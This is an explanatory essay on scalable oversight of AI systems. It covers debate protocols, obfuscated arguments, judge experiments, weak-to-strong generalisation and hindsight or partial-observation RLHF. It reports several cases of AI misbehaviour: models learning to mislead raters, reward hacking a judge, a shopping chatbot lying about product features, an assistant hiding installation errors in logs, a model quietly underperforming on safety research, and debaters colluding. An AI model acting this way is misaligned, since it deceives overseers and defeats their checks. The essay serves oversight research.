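The judge must also rule correctly on the last small step, though she needn't understand everything that led to it. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the debaters agree on three statements about abstract algebra and disagree about whether a fourth follows. Someone who doesn't know what "functor" means can still judge whether it does. But people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If the minister is sure that vaccines don't work in children, Bob may win with a false statement that she finds obvious. She could choose judges who have done well on tests of this bias, or take a majority vote among several who don't all share it.

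The debaters also need similar abilities. Irving has written that Alice shouldn't be able to hide anything from Bob if they are similar models and he can see her reasoning or the material she works from. If she is much stronger, she can choose arguments that he can't answer. A superintelligent agent therefore needs another superintelligent agent as its opponent.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) adds that training must have explored enough strategies to find the best ones, and that someone must solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. It argues that under these conditions, and with good human input, debate would solve outer alignment, meaning that the training reward would favour what people want. The trained agent might still learn only to win debates, without adopting the aim of doing what people want.

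### Errors that nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments, which had come up in experiments on debate. Suppose Alice is dishonest and derives her forecast of 40,000 fewer admissions in 10,000 steps, each of which looks reasonable. Bob knows that the forecast is wrong because a neighbouring country tried the same timetable and admissions rose. So at least one step is false, but neither he nor Alice can tell which.

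If exactly one step is false and the minister checks ten at random, the chance that she finds it is

$$\frac{10}{10{,}000}=0.1\%$$

She would have to check 5,000 steps for an even chance of finding the error. Halving the argument doesn't help either. When the debaters argued about admissions, Bob could work out the correct total for each half. Now he has to guess which half contains the error, about thirteen times in a row, and all his guesses will be right in about one in 10,000 debates.

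The minister will accept false forecasts if she rules for Alice whenever Bob can't name the false step. If she instead rules for Bob whenever he says there must be an error somewhere, she will reject every long argument, including the correct ones. The PSPACE theorem avoids this dilemma only because its debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the error. Even a superintelligent Bob has limits, and a superintelligent Alice could presumably construct arguments whose errors he can't find.

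### Writing out every step

One reply is to make Alice give the whole argument in steps that are each easy to check. In doubly efficient debate, the debaters start from a fixed set of instructions for answering the question, some of which require a person's judgement. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob follows the same instructions and challenges any result that is wrong. The judge rules only on the challenged step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that the debater with the correct answer can expect the higher score even when limited to efficient strategies. Bob can work through all 10,000 steps, so Alice can no longer hide an error among steps that nobody can evaluate.

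People often disagree in their judgements, and the protocol allows for this. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out that version. At each step Alice states the probability that the answer is yes. The debaters draw a random number together, so that neither can rig it, and use it to turn her probability into a yes or a no. If Bob thinks that her probability is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge collects $r$ fresh human judgements on that one question:

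$$r=192\,d^2\log 100,\qquad d=\lceil 150K\rceil$$

The judge rules against Alice if the share of yes answers differs from her probability by at least $1/(4d)$. $K$ measures how much the final verdict depends on small errors in the individual judgements. Even if $K$ is 1, $r$ is about 20 million. A tighter proof could surely reduce this number. A model trained to predict people's judgements could supply most of them, but the minister would then be relying on that model.

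The larger difficulty is that somebody has to write out the full argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) compare this to asking a programmer to document every piece of a program fully enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. An agent that chose the vaccination timetable by methods far beyond ours might have no such argument to write out.

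### Putting a probability on every step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose another reply, prover-estimator debate, in which Alice can still argue briefly. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim. If she can't find a probability that is wrong, Bob wins.

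In the earlier example of 10,000 steps with one unknown error, suppose Bob says that each step has a 99.99 percent chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the error is, so she can't show that any of these numbers is unreasonable. But together they imply one false step on average, enough to leave her conclusion unsupported. Bob has therefore defeated the argument without finding the error, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can do this on average with not much more computing power than Alice has.

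The same tactic also defeats some honest arguments. If all 10,000 steps were true, Bob could give the same probabilities, and each would be wrong by only a hundredth of a percentage point. An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument, meaning one where small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Suppose she cites 12 vaccine trials, and her conclusion holds as long as at least 8 of them are sound. If Bob says each trial is only 95 percent likely to be sound, the expected number of unsound trials is 0.6. The chance that 5 or more are unsound is then at most 0.6/5, or 12 percent, even if the same mistake affected several trials, so her conclusion is still at least 88 percent likely.

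Alice must also know how to defend her smaller claims and be able to find at least one stable argument. The first version of the paper defined stability using the probability of each claim given the others, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects the error by using the probability of each claim taken separately.

If no stable argument exists, the judge rejects the plan even if it is good. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer error, and note that no judge could tell true claims from false ones when both depend on unstable arguments. Rejecting such plans would often be the right policy for the minister, who already has a vaccination programme that works. The same policy could do more harm with the cooling plan, because the council has no working programme to fall back on.

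### Checks by a person, and the side effects of true statements

The person checking can make mistakes too. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues analysed what they call verifiability without transparency, in which a judge in a position like a minister's questions a single model without seeing how it works. She accepts a claim once it has passed enough checks and rejects it if it fails one. Each extra check makes her less likely to accept a false claim, but makes it more likely that someone's mistake will lead her to reject a true one.

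Suppose the minister is told that all 200 clinics will receive their vaccine on time, when in fact one will not. Checking one clinic at random has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the problem. She would need 598 random checks to reduce her chance of accepting the false claim to 5 percent, so she would do better to check each clinic once. If one check in a hundred also wrongly reports a problem, a true claim would pass all 598 only 0.2 percent of the time.

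Random checks work much better when an error anywhere affects most of them. To check whether two large tables of numbers multiply to a third, as an epidemic model might require, a judge can multiply both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time. Five tests leave at most a 3 percent chance of accepting a false claim, and a true one passes 95 percent of the time. A check is therefore useful to a weaker judge if it is likely to expose an error however cleverly the agent answers. Somebody has to design such a check for each type of claim, and the claim must be definitely true or false.

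A debate can have side effects even when its verdict is correct. Holland and colleagues, also in September 2026, point out that a debater can usually win honestly in several ways, and may choose among them for another purpose. For example, Alice could defend the vaccination plan with true examples that also make local clinics look incompetent. In doubly efficient debate with $K=1$, she can also shift every probability by almost 1/600 without giving Bob a winning challenge. Holland and colleagues prove that the information a debater passes on this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

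They measure what the transcript reveals, not whether a judge changes her mind. As a partial remedy, they have the opponent look for small errors that point in the same direction over many rounds. This would catch the shifted probabilities but probably not the choice of examples, since each example is true.

### Yudkowsky and Irving on superintelligence

In August 2026 Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the original debate paper, argued about scalable oversight for 90 minutes at a conference. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky began by saying that current human institutions, or anything close to them, cannot align a superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

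Yudkowsky is pessimistic partly because a system trained on people's ratings also learns their errors. He has asked supporters of such methods to name a simple principle by which flawed judgements could produce reliable ones. He also argued in 2022 that sufficiently intelligent systems could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, and would then act as one agent even if people set them against each other. In a debate, for example, Alice and Bob might agree not to mention an important flaw.

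Irving is optimistic because he thinks opposed agents can keep each other in check if people design the game well. In a June 2026 interview, Reed asked him about his comparison with Lyndon Johnson, who as majority leader of the US Senate watched senators leave the chamber and called the vote when enough of his supporters remained. Irving thinks that an equally skilled opponent could have pointed this out, and that everyone would have agreed to change the rule.

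The comparison shows why a weak judge can sometimes be enough. Once someone explains the trick, nobody needs Johnson's talent to see that it is unfair. This works only if the opponent gains by exposing the trick. The rules of debate provide that incentive during training, because one debater's loss is the other's gain. Yudkowsky objects that the debaters may care more about other aims than about winning. None of the theorems addresses this objection, because they all assume that each debater is trying to win.

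Irving told Reed that the methods AI companies plan to use could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will, because all the evidence comes from models that are not superintelligent. He expects an abrupt change when models pass human level. His team at DeepMind had trained a model to avoid racist answers to factual questions, but after they taught it poetry, it would write horrible racist poems. Irving wants governments to slow AI development now, while researchers work on the theory. So the two men disagree more about whether people could become ready for a superintelligence than about whether they are ready now.

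### Whether value judgements break into parts

The minister has to decide whether the vaccination plan is fair as well as whether the forecast is right. Irving describes amplification and debate as ways to speed up a very large calculation built from human judgements. If those judgements are systematically biased, the calculation gives the wrong answer, and speeding it up doesn't correct it. Biased judgements about facts cause the same problem, but the minister can check a belief about hospital admissions against records, and there are no such records for fairness.

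Some value judgements also concern a whole plan. Suppose the minister looks at each winter's timetable separately and finds all five acceptable, since some district has to come last. She doesn't notice that the same poor district comes last every time. Amplification would miss this if she split the question by year. Debate handles it better, because Bob can point out the pattern in one sentence and she can check it in a minute.

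Conflicts between values are harder. Suppose the plan prevents 40,000 admissions but causes 50 extra deaths among elderly people, whose vaccinations it delays. Alice asks whether preventing 800 admissions is worth one death, and the minister thinks it is. Bob asks whether the state may withdraw protection from people who already have it, knowing that some will die, and the minister thinks it may not. Both questions are small and she is sure of both answers, but they support opposite verdicts. Neither debater has to rely on anything false, as at least one would in a debate about facts, so the result may depend on which question comes last.

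The minister could reduce this problem by deciding before the debate how she weighs deaths against admissions and which groups must not lose protection. The debaters would then argue about whether the plan meets her conditions, which is mostly a question of fact. They could still raise consequences she hadn't considered, and she could change her conditions in response. But if she is open to changing them, a skilled debater could also talk her out of a condition that was right.

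Irving and colleagues think it is reasonable to doubt that debate will work on complex moral questions, even if it works well on simple factual ones. They suggest having judges answer questions on which people tend to be biased, first after one statement and then after two or three, to see whether the bias shrinks. Researchers would need to know in advance which answers are biased to score the experiment, so it couldn't cover moral questions without an agreed answer.

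## How well weaker judges have done in experiments

Debate helps the health minister only if true arguments win in front of real judges, and no theorem can establish that. To find out, researchers give people questions that they can't answer alone but that somebody else can. Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between those of two groups of people. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe three roles:

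- Non-experts want the right answer but lack some of the knowledge or skill needed to find it.
- A model has most of that knowledge but doesn't reliably use it as people wish.
- Experts score the results at the end and may not help before then.

In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model trained on good research, outdated research and many uninformed social media posts. They are not allowed to consult doctors or textbooks. Doctors then score the advice. If non-experts can learn to succeed at such tasks on the first attempt, their method might also work on tasks that have no experts.

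*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to someone who wants software but can't fully specify it. The model writes the requirements, and an expert judges how well they match what the person had in mind. Most researchers use questions with known answers instead of experts, which is cheaper but limits them to questions with definite answers.

### People with a chatbot

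Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran the first test of the design by simply letting people talk to a chatbot. One group answered exam questions from many subjects. The other answered questions about 5,000-word stories and had five minutes for each question, which was too little time to read the story. Each group had five members, who answered 100 questions with the chatbot and then another 100 without it.

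| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| Person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, voting by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The table leaves out two people, one from each group, who scored 84 and 89 percent without help and so hardly counted as non-experts. Bowman and colleagues also showed participants the right answer after each question, so participants could learn which approaches worked in a way that a real supervisor couldn't.

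People with the model did better than either people or the model alone, which looks like evidence that they could tell its good answers from its bad ones. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations and suggest a simpler explanation. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one message with the model. They may just have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. The pattern could also arise because people talk longer about harder questions, but the numbers fit the simpler explanation surprisingly well. Suppose someone knows 43 percent of the answers and guesses among four options on the others. Alone she scores 57 percent. If she accepts the model's answer whenever she doesn't know, and it is right 57 percent of the time, she scores

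$$0.43+0.57\times 0.57\approx 0.75$$

The participants got this score. On the stories, the same rule would have given 72 percent, but the participants scored 77 percent, perhaps because many asked the model for a quotation and then looked it up.

The rule is no use for supervising a superintelligent agent. The evaluator would know almost none of the answers, so following the rule would mean accepting whatever the agent said.

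Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which the rule couldn't help much. Their 192 participants each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four. Participants scored 55 percent alone and 71 percent after talking to the model. They would have scored 75 percent by always agreeing with it.

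Participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40, people caught the model in a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning. But the overall score implies that they also rejected about 18 percent of the model's correct answers. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options, which made them better at catching its errors but didn't significantly raise their overall accuracy. In a second study, people checked a model's answers by searching online and became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong.

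### Two advisers or one

In early experiments with debate, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that reading one or two rounds of argument didn't help people answer hard questions about a story. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had more success with longer debates and better debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They hired 12 members of New York University's debate team, who served as both debaters and judges along with seven others. The debaters had read a science fiction story that the judge hadn't. Each debater defended one of two answers and could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.

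The experiment compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single consultant who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4. When a consultant was lying, judges believed the lie 40 percent of the time. In more than half of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the consultant to reveal the decisive passage, which an opponent in a debate would have had a strong incentive to quote.

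These results should be read with some caution because the team added consultancy partway through the project and the participants changed over the months. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were about as accurate with debate (78 percent) as with consultancy (80 percent). GPT-4 was poor at misleading judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87 percent) than when it argued for the right one (74 percent).

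In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better debates from AI systems. They used stories of the same kind and had the debating model write 16 versions of each argument. Another model then picked the most persuasive version.

| Help for the judge | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
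| Debate | 88% | 76% |

When Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. When they made consultants more persuasive, the judges became less accurate. This is the best evidence so far for the central claim behind debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. One weakness is that their AI judge was too easily persuaded. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says that it believed consultants about 90 percent of the time. His group later trained a better calibrated judge and trained the debaters to win, and found that judge accuracy still rose as the debaters improved.

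Human judges could also tell fairly well when to trust their own verdicts. When Khan and colleagues set aside verdicts in which the judges were less than 75 percent confident, 65 percent of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94 percent of these. A minister could use debate by acting on the confident verdicts and sending the other questions back for more work.

All this depended on genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could have invented a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge couldn't have known. In the debate about flu admissions, the hospital records serve the same purpose as the quotations. The council has no such records of the effects of a compound that nobody has yet released into the ocean.

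### When the judge can see everything

Hiding a story from the judge creates a gap in information, but a superintelligent agent would also reason better than its judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested gaps in both information and reasoning on nine sets of questions, using weaker AI models in place of human judges. On mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was less capable.

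Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. But consultancy is a weak baseline, because the consultant is wrong half the time by design, so a judge who always believes it scores 50 percent. A fairer comparison is with a judge who answers without help. When there was a text hidden from the judge, debate improved on this baseline for all but the weakest judge. Without a hidden text, debate gave at best a small advantage. The weakest judge did worse with debate than without it, and so did a judge that was the same model as the debaters. When there was a hidden text, judges did best when Kenton and colleagues let them read it.

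A more encouraging result for the council comes from tests in which the adviser could choose which answer to defend, as a real one would. Judges in consultancy mostly accepted its answer, right or wrong. Judges in debate noticed its mistakes much more often, but they also sometimes rejected a correct answer.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a weaker judge. One model wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, a second model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, mainly because judges stopped accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better at recognising errors,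 and the judge only summarised its objections. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it is plausible that a critic helps when both conditions hold, and anyone with an answer key could test for them before relying on one.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added nothing. Kenton and colleagues had also found no gain from three rounds over one. This is a problem for the theory of debate, which relies on long exchanges to narrow a dispute to one small point. Perhaps the questions were too short to need narrowing, or perhaps nobody had trained the models to use the extra rounds well.

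Research on critique without a debate is also mixed. Elasky and colleagues note that critics that help people find real flaws sometimes invent others. Earlier researchers found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but are also better critics, so it isn't obvious which effect will be larger as models improve. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument, much as in amplification. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed so often about individual steps that their combined verdict was unreliable.

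### Judges with opinions of their own

The minister may already have strong views about a subject like vaccines, which few people have about an obscure science fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judge factual claims about the disease. Accuracy rose from 63 to 70 percent with debate and fell from 61 to 60 percent with a single adviser. Sceptics improved about as much from debate as the mainstream group.

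The single adviser did the most damage when it was wrong and the judge started out right. Only 49 percent of these judges still gave the correct answer at the end of the conversation. When the judge started out wrong and the adviser was right, 75 percent of judges ended up correct, so advisers were more persuasive when they were right. Mainstream judges were easier to talk out of a correct answer than sceptics.

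*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific developments, such as mirror life, without hiding any text from them. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which is far more capable than the AI debaters in the earlier studies with human judges. Debate raised accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, but a single adviser again made no significant difference.

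Accuracy of 58 percent is a real improvement, but random guessing would have scored 50 percent. The judges started below that because the researchers had recruited many people who held a false belief about the topic, which debate first had to correct. Still, 58 percent is too low to justify approving an ocean-wide project. Voting helped more. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of small groups and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 46 to 65 percent. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate added nothing.

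Debate did not help AI judges as reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85 to 79 percent and cut the small model Gemma-3-4B's from 72 to 48 percent. The larger models already answered most questions correctly without debate, so they had little room to improve.

Carro and colleagues also assembled panels of seven AI judges and instructed some of them to start from a false belief. On panels made up of copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave up a correct answer 17 percent of the time and corrected a wrong one only 9 percent of the time. On panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11 percent of the time and corrected a wrong one 28 percent of the time. Anyone who uses AI judges to supervise an agent should therefore use models from several developers, although models trained on much the same text will still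 share some mistakes.

### Training on a judge's approval

In most of these experiments the advisers didn't learn from the verdicts, but developers intend to use debate in training, where a model can learn over thousands of attempts what its judge will accept. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) measured the effect of this kind of learning on evaluators who had only a few minutes per answer. Training models on people's approval led evaluators to accept wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming tasks.

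Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a debate opponent slows reward hacking. They trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics and rewarded it according to the verdicts of a weaker judge model, which never saw the correct answers. Without an opponent, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, as it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept.

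In the other version, the model also played a critic that was rewarded for persuading the judge that solutions were wrong. The judge stayed about as accurate as it was at the start. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6 and then held steady. The steadiness matters more than the higher peak to anyone without an answer key, because they can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

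The critic had to keep its statements to 150 words at most. In early trials without a limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because length impressed the judge. Kenton and Janzer's team think something like this happens by default in training with debate. They noticed the problem and fixed it because they could understand what had gone wrong. A superintelligent critic might find a weakness in its judges that nobody recognised as one, and the word limit would not protect against that.

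### When the student knows more than the teacher

In weak-to-strong generalisation, researchers train a strong model on a weak judge's uncorrected verdicts instead of helping the judge, and hope that the model learns the task without copying the judge's errors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) tested this by training GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2.

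A student can surpass such a teacher because it already knows a great deal. If a weak model sorts film reviews into positive and negative with many random mistakes, GPT-4 can work out what the task is and then do it properly. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the ceiling is 90 percent and the student scores 75 percent, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. Kenton and Janzer's team used a similar measure for their mathematics experiment, with ordinary AI feedback in place of the weak teacher. Ordinary feedback gave 72.6 percent, debate gave 74.7 percent and training on correct answers gave 77.3 percent, so debate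 recovered (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6), or about 45 percent, of the gap.

On language tasks, Burns and colleagues brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5 by also rewarding it for staying confident when it disagreed with its teacher. They did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task that matters most for RLHF. They also warn that a future model may find human mistakes easy to predict and would then learn to reproduce them. The method depends on the student treating the teacher's errors as random noise, but a student that can predict its teacher very well can find patterns in many of them.

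In April 2026, Anthropic reported in *Automated Alignment Researchers* that it had set copies of Claude to work on this problem. The copies' methods recovered 0.97 of the gap, compared with 0.23 for human researchers' earlier methods. When Anthropic tried the copies' approach at the scale of its production models, it found no significant gain.

The first result shows that AI systems can already outdo people at a piece of alignment research when they get a numerical score for their progress. In the second, that score measured success on only one small experimental setup, and the agents may have found methods particularly suited to it. People noticed this only because they could also run and score the larger test. Relying on such a score also assumes that the agents are trying, and in November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without telling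 anyone.

### Tests that need no answer key

Nobody can mark the forecasts of a system that knows more than everyone else, but people can check whether they fit together. Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for contradictions in three fields:

- A superhuman chess program gave very different evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules.
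- GPT-4 predicted that a sports record would get better and then worse again over the years, which a record can't do.
- An AI system that decided on bail released a defendant only after the researchers had added a crime to his record.

Nobody needs to know the best move, the future record or the right decision on bail to run these checks. The council could test the cooling plan's forecasts in the same way, by asking for the temperature in the fourth year in several forms and from separate copies of the agent. A contradiction would prove that at least one answer was wrong, but consistent answers would prove much less, since a careful liar is also consistent and a superintelligent agent would presumably rarely contradict itself.

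People can also try to narrow the gap by learning from the system. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) searched inside AlphaZero, DeepMind's superhuman chess program, for ideas that don't appear in human games. They kept those that another program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that depended on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and tried new positions. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the new positions than in the first set.

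The study tested only four players, and without a comparison group, some of their improvement could have come from practice. The result is still remarkable because the ideas were new to some of the best players in the world, who learned them from examples without any explanation in words. An evaluator's ability can improve, and the council's oceanographers might learn something about why the doses vary by studying the agent's solutions to simpler problems. But the grandmasters were already close enough to AlphaZero's level to make sense of its moves, and they knew that it was trying to win.

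### The answer key and the size of the gap

In every experiment with judges, the researchers used questions whose answers people already knew, because they couldn't have calculated accuracy otherwise. Most of these questions had only two possible answers. The researchers also improved their methods by seeing where the judges went wrong, as when Kenton and Janzer's team limited how much the critic could write. But a council that approved a harmful plan because of a flaw in its debate rules wouldn't find out in time to change them.

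Questions of value have no answer key. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael doubts that a method for getting true answers would be enough, because people may not ask for what they want, and reflection might change what they think they want. He proposes a version of sandwiching in which someone states what she wants, thinks it over with an AI's help, and states it again. The test is whether she later considers the second version better. Michael accepts that an AI could manipulate her into thinking so, and researchers would first have to work out when to trust such a judgement.

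The debaters also weren't very skilled at deceiving judges. Most had been trained by their developers to be honest, which probably made them worse at defending falsehoods, and Michael and colleagues concede that their human debaters may have missed the best dishonest strategies. In the experiment where judges were 88 percent accurate, they still got about one question in eight wrong. The debaters there couldn't choose the questions, but an agent that wants approval can choose which plan to submit.

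The gap was also far smaller than the one the council faces. In the experiments where debate did best, the judges' only disadvantage was that they hadn't read a story that takes about half an hour to read, and people who had read it could answer nine in ten questions without help. The council has had the whole cooling plan from the start, and reading it has not closed the gap. In other experiments, the judge was a slightly older or smaller model than the debaters, or an ordinary person facing a model that still makes mistakes an expert can spot. Elasky and colleagues cite evidence that debate and three other oversight methods succeed less often as the supervised system grows stronger.

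## Judging by results and by what the agent knows

If the council can't judge the agent's arguments even with help from other AI systems, it could ignore the arguments and look at results. People judge most products this way. Most drivers don't know how a gearbox works, but they notice when the car won't move.

### Goods that buyers can never judge

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which she can judge before paying, from experience goods, which she can judge only by using them. She can see a shirt's colour in the shop but has to eat a meal to know whether it is good. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality she may never learn, such as a repair that her car may not have needed.

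Some of a superintelligent agent's work would be easy to judge, such as a faster computer chip. The cooling plan is only partly easy to judge. The council can check the price of the ships in advance and measure the temperature afterwards, but it can't observe what the temperature would have been without the plan. Suppose the planet cools by only half a degree. The agent might say that the planet would otherwise have warmed by half a degree, so the plan made it a full degree cooler than it would have been. When an agent does the same thing many times, people can estimate what would have happened without it. For instance, they could let it schedule operations at half of a country's hospitals and compare the results with the other half. The council can't make this kind of comparison because it has only one planet.

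Results also arrive late. Diners can learn to avoid a bad restaurant because a meal takes an hour and they eat out often, but the council chooses once and waits eleven years. Suppose the compound starts to harm plankton immediately, surveys reveal the harm after four years, and the compound stays in the water for six years after the last dose. Even if the council stops the plan as soon as the surveys reveal the harm, the plankton will have been exposed for ten years, and stopping won't bring back any species that has died out by then.

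Buyers of credence goods often protect themselves by getting advice from someone other than the seller, as when one mechanic inspects a car and another repairs it. To do the same, the council would need a second superintelligent agent that gained nothing from the plan, and the council would have to judge that agent too.

### Rating advice after the outcome

In ordinary RLHF, people rate an answer as soon as they have read it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that if the answer is advice, they are rating their own forecast of how the advice will turn out. The AI can raise its rating by making their forecast too optimistic.

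They tested this with a chatbot in a simulated shop. The chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger model played the customers and supplied the ratings for training. When the larger model rated the chatbot right after each conversation, satisfaction rose during training, but the customers' choices got worse. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot said two of the three had it when none did.

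Liang and colleagues then delayed the rating until the customer had learned something about her purchase. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, so they used a model to simulate them. The simulator may get some outcomes wrong, but it doesn't see what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't make them look better by exaggerating.

They compared the two kinds of training by having 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other. Participants rated the chatbot, found out whether anything they had bought met their requirement, and rated it again. A choice was worth 1 for the cheapest suitable product, less for a more expensive suitable one, 0 for buying nothing, and −1 for an unsuitable product.

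| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from purchases returned | 64% | 23% |

Someone who saw only the first row would think the two chatbots were equally good. This is strong evidence for delaying ratings when the outcome becomes clear soon afterwards, as it does with a television. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

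Only the agent could simulate the ocean well enough to judge the cooling plan. Leaving the agent's argument for the plan out of the simulator's input would stop the agent from gaining by exaggeration. But the agent chooses the plan, and it could pick one whose harms the simulator misses, just as it could pick one that the experts would misjudge.

### When people see only part of the result

Even after eleven years, the council would see thermometer readings, satellite images and fishery reports, not the ocean itself. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what RLHF teaches an AI when the people who rate it see only part of what happened.

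In the main example, an assistant has two pieces of software to install, and a person rates its work by reading a log. The assistant has installed the first piece and must decide whether to try the second. It can set the log to leave out error messages, so that a failed installation looks the same as one it never tried. The table gives each outcome's true value, which includes a penalty of 1 for hiding an error, and the value estimated by a reader who is 80 percent sure that a silent log hides a failure.

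| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second installation succeeded | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| It failed and the log says so | One success and an error | −4 | −4 |
| It failed and the assistant hid the error | One success | −5 | −3.8 |
| The assistant never tried | One success | 1 | −3.8 |

The reader is very suspicious, but she still rates a hidden failure above an honest one, so the assistant learns to hide its errors. If $p$ is her suspicion that a log reporting no errors is hiding one, she rates that log at $1-6p$. She rates an admitted failure at −4, so hiding an error gets the assistant a higher rating whenever $p$ is below 5/6.

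More suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose the second installation has only one chance in ten of succeeding. The assistant should stop after the first, because stopping is worth 1 and continuing is worth −2.5 on average. But a reader who is 90 percent suspicious values a silent log at −4.4. The assistant therefore tries the second installation with full logging, just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

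Lang and colleagues prove a result for cases where what happened completely determines what the person sees. With unlimited feedback, RLHF favours whatever behaviour looks best to her. If no behaviour both is best and looks best, the trained system must have at least one of two faults. Deceptive inflation means that the system leads her to overestimate its results more than the best behaviour would, which makes it look better. Overjustification means that it leads her to underestimate its results less than the best behaviour would, but achieves worse results. An agent might overjustify the cooling plan by sending its ships to the places with the most thermometers instead of the places where the compound does the most good.

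Developers can partly correct for this by telling the training algorithm what the rater can and can't see. In four small tests, this led to the best behaviour three times, while ordinary RLHF never did. But some information can't be recovered from any number of ratings. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had set it to hide errors, so developers can't learn from ratings how much the person would mind that setting.

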